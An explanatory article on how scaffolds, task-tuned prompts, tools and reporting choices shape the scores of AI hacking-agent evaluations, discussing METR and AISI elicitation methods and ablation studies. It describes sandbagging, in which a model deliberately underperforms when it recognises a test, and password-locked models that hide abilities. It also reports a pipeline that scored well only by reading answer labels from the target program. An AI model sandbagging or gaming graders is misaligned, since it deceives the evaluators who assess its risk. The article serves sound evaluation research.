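# How much of an AI hacking result belongs to the evaluators: scaffolds and task-tuned prompts in offensive agent tests

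## What evaluators prepare before a hacking test starts

Offensive agent tests measure whether an AI system can break into computers. Researchers set up a vulnerable program or network in isolation, connect a language model to it through software that lets the model run commands, and record whether the attack works. AI companies, government institutes and university groups run these tests and use the scores to help judge how much a model could help a real attacker.

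Before a run begins, evaluators have already decided much of what the agent will do. They have written its instructions, chosen its tools, fixed the order of its work and set the point at which it must stop, often after watching earlier versions fail on the same tasks. Researchers call the agent autonomous because, during the run, the model issues every command and reads every reply without human intervention. Some of the preparation only allows the model to operate, while some solves part of the problem in advance, and the success rate can look the same in both cases.

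### How an agent works and how testers score it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold (many authors write "harness"), the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. An older, broader definition counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent, and *AI Agents That Matter* gives a thermostat as an example.

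Many agents use a loop that comes from *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. The model first writes a thought, which is reasoning that changes nothing outside the conversation, and then an action, which the scaffold carries out. The scaffold adds the result, called the observation, to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. In a hacking test, the thought might be that the target could be running an old file server, the action might be a command that lists the machine's services, and the observation would be that list. Even this simple loop included human help, because the original prompts contained between one and six worked examples in which a person had written the thoughts and actions for a task of the same kind.

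A plain agent is a model run in a simple loop, with a command line and general instructions but no components built for the test's tasks.

Many of the tasks come from capture the flag (CTF), a security exercise in which the solver must recover a hidden string called the flag. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) reduced such a task to an instruction, a set of files and the hidden flag, all inside a virtual container where a destructive command does no harm. It took 100 tasks from picoCTF, an existing collection. Scoring needs no judgement because it only checks whether the agent submitted the right string.

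Other tests use flaws from real software. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has a short public description of each known flaw, called the CVE description. The agent receives this description in the one-day setting and must find the flaw itself in the zero-day setting. *CVE-Bench* (2025), a set of vulnerable web applications, supports both. Its builders typically spent 5 to 24 person-hours on each application, setting it up and reproducing the known exploit to confirm the flaw. So someone has usually solved the task before the agent sees it, and the same person may also write the agent's prompt.

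Models vary from one run to the next, so testers often allow several attempts and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that solves a task on one attempt in five has a pass@1 of 20%. If the attempts are independent, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The right figure depends on the use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k when one success is enough, as it often is for an attacker.

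Held-out tasks are tasks that nobody used while building or revising the agent. Testing on them can reveal whether the agent works only on the tasks its builders used.

An ablation is a rerun with one component removed or replaced, to see how much the result depended on it. When Yao and colleagues deleted the thoughts from their own method's prompts, accuracy on a fact-checking test fell from 60.9% to 58.9%. But ablations can mislead about causes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reruns the method with finer changes and finds that OpenAI's GPT models did better when the reasoning no longer alternated with the actions, and that weaker or even irrelevant guidance did not hurt performance. The reasoning text may have helped for some reason other than the one its inventors gave. A more recent study of software-engineering agents, *Beyond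 the Model* (2026), isolates five scaffold components while holding models and tasks fixed. In hacking research, Happe and Cito (2026) complain in *Cochise* that existing systems often bundle architecture, prompts and tools, which makes it hard to see what they gain over a simple agent.

### Where human knowledge enters

Testers have a good reason to prepare an agent well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to know the upper limit of what a model can do, and a poor set-up hides it. Elicitation is the work done after training to get the best performance from a model, using prompts, tools, scaffolds, more attempts and sometimes fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers most of these. The elicitation gap is the difference between what one evaluator got from a model and what a better-equipped party could get.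 Any elicitation technique can also give the agent part of the solution. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, count prompt assembly, tool-call handling, retries, summaries and stopping as scaffold decisions. According to AISI, earlier testing exercises showed that small changes in method can change results a great deal. Human knowledge can enter a test in six main ways.

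Information about the task is the most visible thing evaluators prepare. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws in which the agent must produce an input that crashes the faulty program. It gives the agent one of four levels of information. Level 0 is only the source code, level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of where the program crashes, and level 3 adds the developers' own fix. Telling an agent where the target is and what a flag looks like is near the elicitation end of the range, while giving it the fix is near the other end, though researchers disagree about using the higher levels. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) uses level 1 because levels 2 and 3 "leak parts of the solution". Wang and colleagues defend level 3 as realistic because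 attackers routinely study published patches to find out what they repaired. They can both be right, since a hint can be realistic and still help the agent, but a success at level 3 is evidence about turning patches into attacks and little evidence about finding flaws.

To prepare the descriptions, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the developers' notes on each fix, and they discarded cases whose notes lacked details such as the rough location and root cause. A level 1 agent therefore never gets the useless bug reports that working analysts regularly receive. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) uses similar levels for web applications. The agent starts with only an address, and at the next level it learns which pages contain vulnerabilities. In an early test by Fang and colleagues, which García-Carrasco and colleagues cite, GPT-4 exploited most of the flaws in the one-day setting.

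Instructions are harder to classify, because there is no sharp line between general and specific advice. "Make a plan, check each result and do not give up early" would help with almost any task, but a list of the tricks that solved last week's failures helps mainly with those same tasks. Such a list is a task-tuned prompt, meaning one that contains knowledge chosen for the test's own tasks or that somebody revised after seeing results on them. García-Carrasco and colleagues avoided task-tuning by using the benchmark's own prompt word for word.

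Among tools, a working command line is the clearest case of elicitation, and without one the test measures very little. A tool wrapper is code that turns a complex tool or procedure into one simple command for the model. Wrappers differ in how much of the work they do. One that shortens a long output to fit the model's memory leaves the analysis to the model, while one that finds and exploits the weak point performs the decisive step. Standard penetration-testing tools fall between these two. Happe and Cito, for example, run their agent's commands on Kali Linux, an operating system with common tools of this kind already installed. These tools contain a great deal of human expertise, but anyone can download them, so they would also belong in an attacker-available scaffold, meaning one that a specified kind of attacker could obtain or build with realistic skill, time and money.

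Testers also take tools away. García-Carrasco and colleagues left out the compiler and the Python interpreter because an agent that could build the target could test its guesses without submitting them, and they wanted the number of submissions to reflect its strategy. However, one task's archive accidentally still held the project's build directory, and in 27 of 36 runs the agent ran the target program from there. Such mistakes are a reason to inspect what agents actually use as well as what the designers list.

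The amount of human-written code is a crude measure of preparation. Happe and Cito counted the core code, including prompts and tools, of four hacking agents: 630 lines for their own Cochise, 1,822 for PentestGPT, 4,902 for Incalmo, which attacks networks of several machines, and 9,100 for CAI. The PentestGPT count excludes Anthropic's Claude Code, which PentestGPT runs on. Line counts also don't distinguish logging code from attack code, and ten lines of attack code may matter more than a thousand lines of logging.

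A workflow is the order of steps, roles and checks that the scaffold imposes on the model. In Cochise, a planner keeps a running list of tasks and hands them one at a time to an executor. The executor works through a ReAct loop, returns a summary and is then discarded, so that stale details do not pile up. This workflow only organises the work, and would suit a system administrator equally well. But if a workflow sends the agent to the login page, then the backup folder, then the password file because the known solution follows that order, the evaluators have done the agent's planning. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) think that most offensive agents still depend on workflows. They also think that expert-designed workflows succeed because they make the AI behave like a human practitioner, which would mean that some of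 the practitioner's skill is in the workflow.

Even a general workflow can help on one kind of task and hurt on another. Yang and colleagues tried several on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. On database queries, ReAct had a success rate of 58.7%, compared with 47.3% for a simple instruction to keep trying. On command-line tasks, it cut the rate from 46.5% to 20.5%. Some of the difference may come from the stopping rule. Under the "keep trying" instruction, a run continued until the grader registered success or ten turns had passed, whereas the ReAct agent had to decide when it was finished.

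Budgets seem less of a concern by comparison, since more time adds no knowledge. Testers cap turns, running time, money or tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 a run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a frontier model completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Nearly all of this improvement seems to come from eliciting ability the model already has. The exception is a budget that allows many attempts, combined with a grader that gives feedback on each one. If the answer is a four-digit code, and the agent may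 submit ten thousand guesses and learn at once which is right, it can find the code from the grader's feedback alone, without hacking anything.

Finally, someone chooses which configuration to report. Comparing several general set-ups on practice tasks and then running the best one once on held-out tasks is sound elicitation. But if a team tries twenty prompts on the test itself and publishes the best result for each task, it has used its results on the test to pick its prompts. Milder versions of this are common, and chance alone inflates the scores they report. If three identical agents each have a 10% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, the best of their three scores will average about 14%. *CVE-Bench* has 40 tasks, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) notes that the original paper gave the best rates over three agents. *CyberEvolver* lists four figures from that paper, from 7.0% to 12.5% depending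 on the setting and measure. The summary table of Zhuo and colleagues includes only the 12.5%.

### One task, three set-ups

In an invented CTF task, the agent receives an encrypted note containing the flag, along with the short program that encrypted it. The program made its secret key from the computer's clock time, to the second. The file's date shows the day the note was encrypted, so there are only 86,400 possible keys, one for each second of that day, and a computer can try them all in moments.

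The plain agent gets a command line, a Python interpreter and the instruction to find the flag. It has to read the program, recognize that secrets generated from a clock are easy to guess, use the file's date to narrow the guesses, write the search and pick out the one readable result.

For the second agent, the testers add a paragraph of domain advice to the prompt. In encryption tasks, they advise the agent to look at how the program made its key and, if it used the clock, to try every second around the file's date. The third agent also has a purpose-built command that takes the name of an encrypted file, runs the whole search and prints any readable text. In that agent's prompt, the testers recommend using the command on encrypted notes.

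| Step towards the flag | Plain agent | Agent with domain prompt | Agent with purpose-built tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspecting the clock | Model | Prompt suggests it, model confirms it | Author of the tool |
| Using the file's date to narrow the search | Model | Prompt | Author of the tool |
| Writing the search | Model | Model | Author of the tool |
| Starting it on the right file | Model | Model | Model |
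| Submitting the flag | Model | Model | Model |

All three agents can score a full point without human intervention. But a much weaker model could also pass with the tool, and so could a ten-line script with no model. A held-out task would reveal the difference. For example, if a second note had a key made from a short password, the plain agent might adapt, but the tool would be useless.

The middle case is hard to classify because it depends on where the paragraph of advice came from. If it came from a textbook and the testers had never seen the note, it resembles what any student of the subject brings to an exercise. If they wrote it after watching the plain agent fail on this note, it is a task-tuned prompt. The words could be identical, so one would need to know how the prompt was written to tell which it is. The plain agent is not a neutral standard either. If the testers had forgotten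 to include the Python interpreter or had stopped the run after five turns, its failure would have shown little about the model.

These preparations may reveal what the model can do, or they may do the work for it. Capability attribution means stating how much of a result is due to the model, and how much to the scaffold, the information supplied and the evaluation protocol. Researchers hold three views on it. On one view, which underlies AISI's protocol, a good scaffold brings out an ability the model already had, so a success counts as the model's own. A more sceptical view holds that a heavily engineered test measures the skill of the people who engineered it. The third view, close to that of Zhang and colleagues, is that a score describes only the model and scaffold together, and that nobody can conclude anything definite about either alone until somebody varies them separately.

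## The argument that strong elicitation shows what a model can already do

Evaluators who defend heavy preparation argue that someone who wants to break into a company with a language model will not give up when the first prompt fails. The attacker will rewrite the prompt, add tools, copy a better scaffold from the internet and, if they have the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), fine-tune it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do without human help, gave this as one reason for the elicitation guidelines it published in March 2024. It also worried that a developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide when evaluators push for the best performance. AISI's elicitation protocol has a similar purpose.

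If attackers tune their agents and evaluators do not, the test will underestimate the risk. Models often fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In a hacking test, a model might stop halfway to ask for permission when no user is there to answer, and score zero on a task it could have finished.

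The rest of the argument is simple mathematics. Let M be the set of all set-ups that count as fair, and let p(m) be the model's true success rate with set-up m. On this view, the model's capability C is the highest success rate that any fair set-up would give:

C = max p(m), over all m in M

An evaluator tries only a few set-ups, so any evaluator's score is a lower bound on C, the best success rate across all possible set-ups. If the evaluator tried three, with true success rates of 5%, 20% and 35%, then C is at least 35% and could be much higher. One success is enough to show that some set-up brings the capability out, but failure with the set-ups tried doesn't rule out success with another.

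The conclusion follows only if the 35% reflects the true rate rather than luck and all three set-ups belong in M. Most of the disagreement is about what belongs in M.

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release also needs an upper bound on what it can do, and elicitation gives only a lower bound. Strong elicitation should bring that lower bound closer to the model's actual limit. To cover the remaining gap, METR's evaluation protocol adds a safety margin for improvements that other people might make later.

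### METR's line between fixable failures and real limits

METR's guidelines are probably the fullest early attempt to define which improvements are fair. They begin with basic elicitation. METR asks evaluators to fine-tune the model at least for following instructions, using tools and general agency (roughly, pursuing a goal over many steps). The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and read the output, and handle tasks too long for its memory. If evaluators have several versions of the model or scaffold, they should use the one that performs best.

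The evaluators then improve the agent on a development set of tasks and take the final score from a held-out test set. They read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Examples from METR | What evaluators may do on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left; a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix the problem and rerun, patch the run and continue it, or count it as a success |
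| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical idea; it cannot use information from earlier in the run | Leave the failure, after an honest attempt to cure such failures on the development set |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that its budget runs out; a browsing tool misreads certain websites | Treat it as spurious, or work on it in the development set and leave what remains |

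METR calls a failure spurious if a small change would fix it and the same change would work on nearly every other task. For failures of disposition, such as giving up early, METR adds that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to notice and correct the mistake.

The same rule applies to knowledge. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date or how its own tools work, the failure is spurious, since one paragraph in every prompt would fix it. But METR counts a failure as real if the model lacks domain expertise or needs hints specific to particular tasks.

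In the earlier example of the encrypted note, the plain agent might fail because it never suspects that the key came from the clock. METR's rules would count that as a real failure, and evaluators who saw it on the test set could not add advice about the clock to the prompt and run the task again. But if they had written the same advice after a similar failure on the development set, they could keep it in the prompt for the test. METR's distinction therefore also depends partly on where the advice came from.

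METR allows evaluators to count a spurious failure as a success without rerunning it, which fits poorly with the idea of an existence proof. The score then includes attacks that never worked, based on a prediction that a slightly better agent would have succeeded. That prediction may be sensible, especially when the alternative is to call a model safe because of a formatting bug, but it doesn't demonstrate that the model can carry out the attack.

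Other METR rules also guard against scores that are too low. Evaluators may not use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score. When a success looks suspicious, METR recommends altering and rerunning the task only if there is a clear bug or if new human attempts show that the task is much easier than first measured. METR wants to prevent developers from making a model look safe by explaining away its successes. This is a reasonable precaution for a safety test, but it makes the score a poor estimate of what the model did unaided. METR also has some checks against inflated scores. It tells evaluators to look for memorised answers, and it treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a sign that they have fitted the agent to the tasks.

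METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation under these rules or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure are distinct. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### How much elicitation added

In a study from the same month, METR (2024) tried to measure how much ability elicitation could bring out, using 195 held-out tasks. It started with the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. With a basic scaffold, this model succeeded about 5% of the time. The June 2023 release of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded about 30% of the time with the same kind of scaffold.

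METR then spent what it called "nontrivial effort" on the scaffold. It added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning, and in the final version the agent generated eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of about six points and the difference was not statistically significant.

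In these results, two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model, so a poor scaffold can easily hide what a model can do. The results give less support to the idea that clever engineering reveals much more once a developer has trained a model well. METR noted that its estimates could be off in either direction. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's training. It had also not focused on dangerous tasks, where easy improvements may remain. Only two of the 195 tasks came from HackTheBox, a hacking practice site, so the study has little direct bearing on offensive agents.

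In August 2024, METR applied its three categories to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Human annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of the mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and the other six as tradeoffs. By this classification, about half the failures came from problems that general improvements could plausibly fix.

METR then tested the idea on ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Staff went back to the point of the mistake, sampled several new actions from the model and continued with the first that didn't repeat the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. METR also found that GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised this kind of mistake in all 20 cases it was shown, which suggests that software could do the filtering and that the fix needs no expert.

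Four out of ten is weak evidence, though. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some of the runs might also have succeeded on a second try without any filter. Half of the runs that still failed did so because the model began repeating itself, so fixing one spurious failure sometimes exposed another.

METR's later tests mostly report a time horizon, a task-length measure like AISI's but usually at a success rate of 50% rather than 80%. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, the estimate was below one hour, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks. In February, METR (2026) compared scaffolds on two other models, resampling its results at random many times to see how often one scaffold beat the other. With Anthropic's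 Claude Opus 4.5, the commercial scaffold Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%.

This is surprising given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI have put into these products. METR's explanation is that the companies built them for people who check on the work as it goes along. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more for a user who was not there. So a scaffold that took a lot of work to build can still be weak for a particular test. The results also suggest that these commercial scaffolds would not have brought out much more ability, at least on software tasks, but neither experiment used a scaffold built for hacking.

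By this time METR was trying to establish upper bounds, which required the developers' help. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that OpenAI had told it about any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. It had not independently verified these assurances. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model (apparently one without the usual restrictions), its raw reasoning text and a guide for setting up Codex. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. Such inside knowledge can make an evaluator's set-up much stronger, but the claim that no better set-up exists then depends partly on trusting the developer.

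In September 2024 METR also suggested that the US AI Safety Institute expand its guidance on elicitation. In January 2025 it argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now directs attention to what happens inside AI companies, including incidents with their internal agents and how much those agents speed up research. METR still tests individual models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

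### Attackers who improve the agent and models that hold back

An upper bound can apply to either of two dangers, which require different assumptions. The first is what a human adversary could do by improving the agent. The evaluators' result limits this danger only if they are at least as good at improving the agent as the adversary, which depends on staff, skill, time and access. Thirty specialists working for two months can probably match a lone criminal, but three researchers working for two weeks cannot match a state's hacking unit.

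The bound also goes out of date as people publish better scaffolds. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can repeat the test with each new scaffold and restrict access if the model proves more dangerous. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer restrict access, so for the bound to hold, the evaluators must have anticipated the scaffolds that researchers and hobbyists will build over the following years.

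The other danger is that ordinary use brings out an ability the test missed, even though nobody has improved the agent. A model might sandbag, meaning that it deliberately performs badly when it recognises a test, and then perform well after release. Hiring more prompt writers would not help much. Evaluators can instead fine-tune the model to do its best, but this works only if the model also holds back on the training tasks, deliberately weak answers score lower than good ones, and the training then removes the habit. Graders may not recognise a deliberately weak answer to a problem they could not solve themselves, and training cannot reward a winning strategy that the model never tries.

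In both cases, the test tasks also have to be close enough to the real ones for the result to carry over. Offensive agent tests with elaborate scaffolds mainly address the human adversary. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the model or a tool supplied the decisive skill, provided the adversary could get the tool. The difference is very important, though, for the claim that the model could already do the task.

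### Models with a hidden ability

In an ordinary test, no one knows in advance whether the model has the ability, so it is hard to tell whether better prompts revealed it or supplied it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose hidden abilities they already knew.

Researchers trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, in which case it answered at full strength. They then tried different methods of restoring its full performance without the password, on coding problems, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and criticism of faulty code. Because the password always brought out the full ability, they could measure how much of it each method recovered.

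When the model had to write long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on problems from one area often unlocked others too, and did so completely for mathematics. One example cannot teach a model to program, so in these cases the training must have revealed an ability the model already had. This is the best evidence for latent capability because the experiment rules out the explanation that training taught the model the skill.

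The methods did not always work. With examples from a weaker model, the locked model did not reach its full performance, however many examples the researchers used. When they had no good examples and could only reward correct answers, success depended on how well the locked model performed initially. In mathematics, where the weak model it imitated was very bad, it produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some small models from the start of their training, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Abilities hidden for natural reasons, rather than by deliberate locking, could be even harder to recover.

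*The Elicitation Game* (2025) extends the method to prompting and to activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. It also introduces a way of hiding an ability, based on circuit-breaking, that resists elicitation better than the original password lock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the real capability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability hidden by the new method. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

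Writing code is much closer to hacking than answering multiple-choice questions is. So if evaluators have only tried prompts, a low score in a hacking test is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. This supports the claim that scores are lower bounds, but not the further claim that whatever an agent achieves with a good scaffold was already in the model, because neither experiment was about scaffolds. Greenblatt and colleagues say that locked models may be of little use for studying tools, which they think can expand what a system can do.

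### What one success proves

A successful run proves that one model completed one task with a particular scaffold and particular information. It shows that the model itself can do the task only if the rest of the set-up did not do the decisive part. In the encrypted-note example, the purpose-built tool did that part, yet the same reasoning would imply that the model has a latent ability to break the encryption.

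Greenblatt and colleagues propose a criterion for calling a capability "latent". A model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that does not in effect provide the capability. Their example is translating single words from French into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. In the notation above, only the first prompt belongs in M.

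The criterion settles the extreme cases but leaves many in between unclear. A prompt might contain a dictionary of only ten words, or notes on the words that students most often get wrong. The equivalent in hacking might be a list of common mistakes in web applications, or a tool that checks for one of them. Reasonable people could set the limit in different places, and a team that wants a high score has an incentive to allow more help. METR's rule is useful here because it is easier to check whether the same text would help on nearly every task.

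Greenblatt and colleagues also define a capability over a representative set of inputs, so a single success does not establish one. An agent that decrypts one note after a hint about clocks has not shown that it can break weak encryption in general. The same doubt applies to InterCode's CTF tasks, where scores rose as researchers built better agents.

Someone who cares only about attacks could drop the word "latent" and let M contain every set-up that a given attacker could obtain, including finished tools. The score would then be a valid lower bound on the danger from that attacker, however much of the work the tools do. But C would differ between attackers, and it would rise whenever somebody published a better tool, even if the model had not changed.

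## The argument that a heavily engineered test measures its engineers

If a score rises while the model stays the same, the rise must come from something else, and sceptics of engineered tests attribute it to the people who built the rest of the agent. The idea is older than language-model agents. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers who can build unlimited knowledge of a task into a system can reach any score on it without making the system better at anything else.

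*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of small video games whose rules the player has to work out. Its designers say they want to measure the general intelligence of AI systems, not the human intelligence that goes into a system designed for their games. To demonstrate the problem, they released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human play. When they released the benchmark in March 2026, they therefore tested every model on the official leaderboard with the same short prompt and no tools.

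The argument that a heavily engineered test measures its engineers usually mixes three claims. Substitution means that human-written parts perform the hard step, as the purpose-built tool did with the encrypted note. Fitting means that the evaluators revised the scaffold using the same tasks they later scored it on, which is one way to produce a task-tuned prompt. Selection means that they tried many configurations and reported the best.

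Evaluators can substitute for the model, fit the agent to the tasks, or select the best result, and each can happen without the others. Someone who writes a tool from a textbook before seeing the test can substitute for the model without fitting the tasks. Selection doesn't require any skill, since a team could run twenty identical copies of one agent and publish the top score.

Fitting, selection and substitution also need different checks. Held-out tasks expose fitting and selection, because task-specific tricks and good luck don't carry over to new tasks. They can miss substitution, because a tool that performs the hard step on the test may also perform it on the held-out tasks. To detect substitution, evaluators need to run the agent without the tool. Substitution is the main worry about Incalmo, whose human-written code carries out attack steps.

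### Nine planted flaws and a very small model

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, ran this kind of ablation on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type. They also included correct uses of dangerous functions to expose scanners that only look for keywords.

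The full pipeline had two phases. In the first, several copies of the model, each with its own role, examined the source code alongside a set of text patterns that flag risky code. Another layer of code translated the findings into standard labels for types of flaw. In the second phase, the pipeline fuzzed the program, feeding it malformed inputs until something broke, while AddressSanitizer, a standard debugging tool, reported memory misuse. The researchers wrote the starting inputs by hand, and the model produced variations on them. With seven agents working over three rounds, the pipeline found all nine flaws. A full run took about four minutes.

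Riegler and colleagues then switched off the text patterns, the handmade inputs and the labelling layer, and kept the model and the target program the same. A flaw now counted only if the model either wrote an input that crashed the program or cited the faulty line. The model found two of the nine flaws by citing the line and none by crashing the program. It cited six lines in all and named the right type of flaw for only one. The inputs it wrote to crash the program included placeholder text and commands that broke off halfway.

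The researchers also recorded which parts of the full pipeline had found each flaw.

| Planted flaw | What found it in the full pipeline |
|---|---|
| Stack buffer overflow | Text patterns and fuzzing |
| Heap buffer overflow | Fuzzing |
| Format string error | Fuzzing |
| Use of memory after its release | Fuzzing |
| Double release of memory | Fuzzing |
| Null pointer error | Fuzzing |
| Command injection | Text patterns and fuzzing |
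| Integer overflow | A search for risky arithmetic |
| Hard-coded credentials | A text search, and the model's citation |

Fuzzing found seven of the nine flaws, and conventional searches of the source code found the other two. The model was credited only with finding the hard-coded credentials, which the text search had also found. Substitution is therefore a fair description of what happened on this program. The model may have helped with the fuzzing, since it wrote variations on the handmade inputs. Running the same pipeline without the model would show whether those variations made a difference.

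Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also involved a lot of fitting. They built five versions of the scaffold and tested them against the same nine flaws. The last flaw they recovered was the integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space that holds it. The pipeline found it only after they added a search for the kind of arithmetic that causes it. They describe the final score as "close to a fixed point of its own design".

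An early version had also scored 100%, but only because the code that collected the results was reading the answers from comments in the planted program that labelled the flaws. After the researchers removed the labels and corrected the code, the pipeline found eight of the nine flaws with five agents. A table of results would not distinguish the false 100% from the genuine one that came later.

Riegler and colleagues accept that the full pipeline's score of 9 out of 9 means little by itself. They put more weight on the gap between that score and the unaided model's, and argue that no amount of work on the scaffold would make the unaided model find the flaws. They are right about the unaided model, but revising the scaffold raised the full pipeline's score and so widened the gap. On a program the researchers had never seen, the full pipeline would probably find a smaller share of the flaws,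 and the scaffold's contribution would look smaller too.

The study has other serious limits. It tested one invented program, and the results varied so much that the same configuration could find none of the flaws by citation in one run and four in another. It also used only one very small model, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would manage without the scaffold.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, give some reason to think that a stronger model would need less help. They searched a real production codebase for flaws that nobody had made public, so they could not have fitted their scaffold to a list of known answers. They compared a minimal prompt with an engineered one that included a map of which functions call each other. The engineered version raised the severity-weighted yield of flaws by 86% for a 31-billion-parameter model, 36%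 for a mid-tier model, 20% for a strong but cheap one, and 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 2% gain is within the variation between runs. All runs kept the code that picks out suspicious files, so the study measures only part of what the scaffold contributes. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a frontier model would depend on its scaffold as heavily as the 1.2-billion-parameter model did.

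Heavy engineering also does not show that the engineers' work substituted for the agent's ability, and some of it apparently makes agents worse. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 13 open-source hacking frameworks on a common set of tasks. Six of the frameworks included a knowledge base, and three of those did significantly better without it. One rose from 42 points to 57, because the stored material had often not matched the target and had led the agent to try the wrong kind of attack. Two general coding agents with minimal prompts scored 72 and 69, more than most of the purpose-built frameworks.

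### Revising the scaffold on the test

Evaluators who revise a scaffold after reading failed runs can't easily tell which of their changes are general improvements. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the evaluators admitted that they had developed their scaffold on tasks that overlapped with the scored ones. They thought the effect was small because they had avoided task-specific changes, except in the browsing tools, and because informal observation suggested that the agents were about as capable on new tasks. They said that separate tasks for development would be ideal. The following year, *AI Agents That Matter* reported that most of the agent benchmarks it examined had no suitable held-out set, including seven that had none and gave no indication of adding one.

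The ARC-AGI-3 designers tested fitting more directly. They hired researchers to build general scaffolds while looking at only three of the games, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set. With one of these scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The designers conclude that a scaffold's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen games. Their example supports this only in part. Neither game was among the three the researchers worked from, so the scaffold apparently did carry over to one new game but not to the other, a difference that an average score would hide.

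Fitting an agent to a test no longer requires a human engineer, because language models can now do the revising. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, produced strong gains on a first batch of command-line tasks, but that these gains transferred weakly or even negatively to a later batch.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested a method in which a model reads the agent's failures and rewrites its scaffold, including its prompts, tools and memory. They divided 89 command-line tasks into 45 for revising the scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 held out for testing. Across three models, the average success rate on the held-out tasks was 63.2% with both the original and revised scaffolds.

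They take this as a sign of severe overfitting, but their other results suggest something milder. When they revised and scored the scaffold on the same tasks, pass@1 rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, while pass@5 was much higher, at 79.0%. The revisions hardly helped even on the tasks they were meant for, and most of the apparent gain came from having more tries. Wang and colleagues point out that running the original scaffold several times and keeping whichever attempt passed did better still.

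### Picking the best of twenty scaffolds

Suppose a team builds 20 scaffolds around one model and tries each of them on 40 tasks. All 20 have the same true success rate, 30%, so each solves 12 tasks on average. Suppose also that their scores are independent. The number of tasks a scaffold solves then has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7), which is about 2.9 tasks or 7 percentage points.

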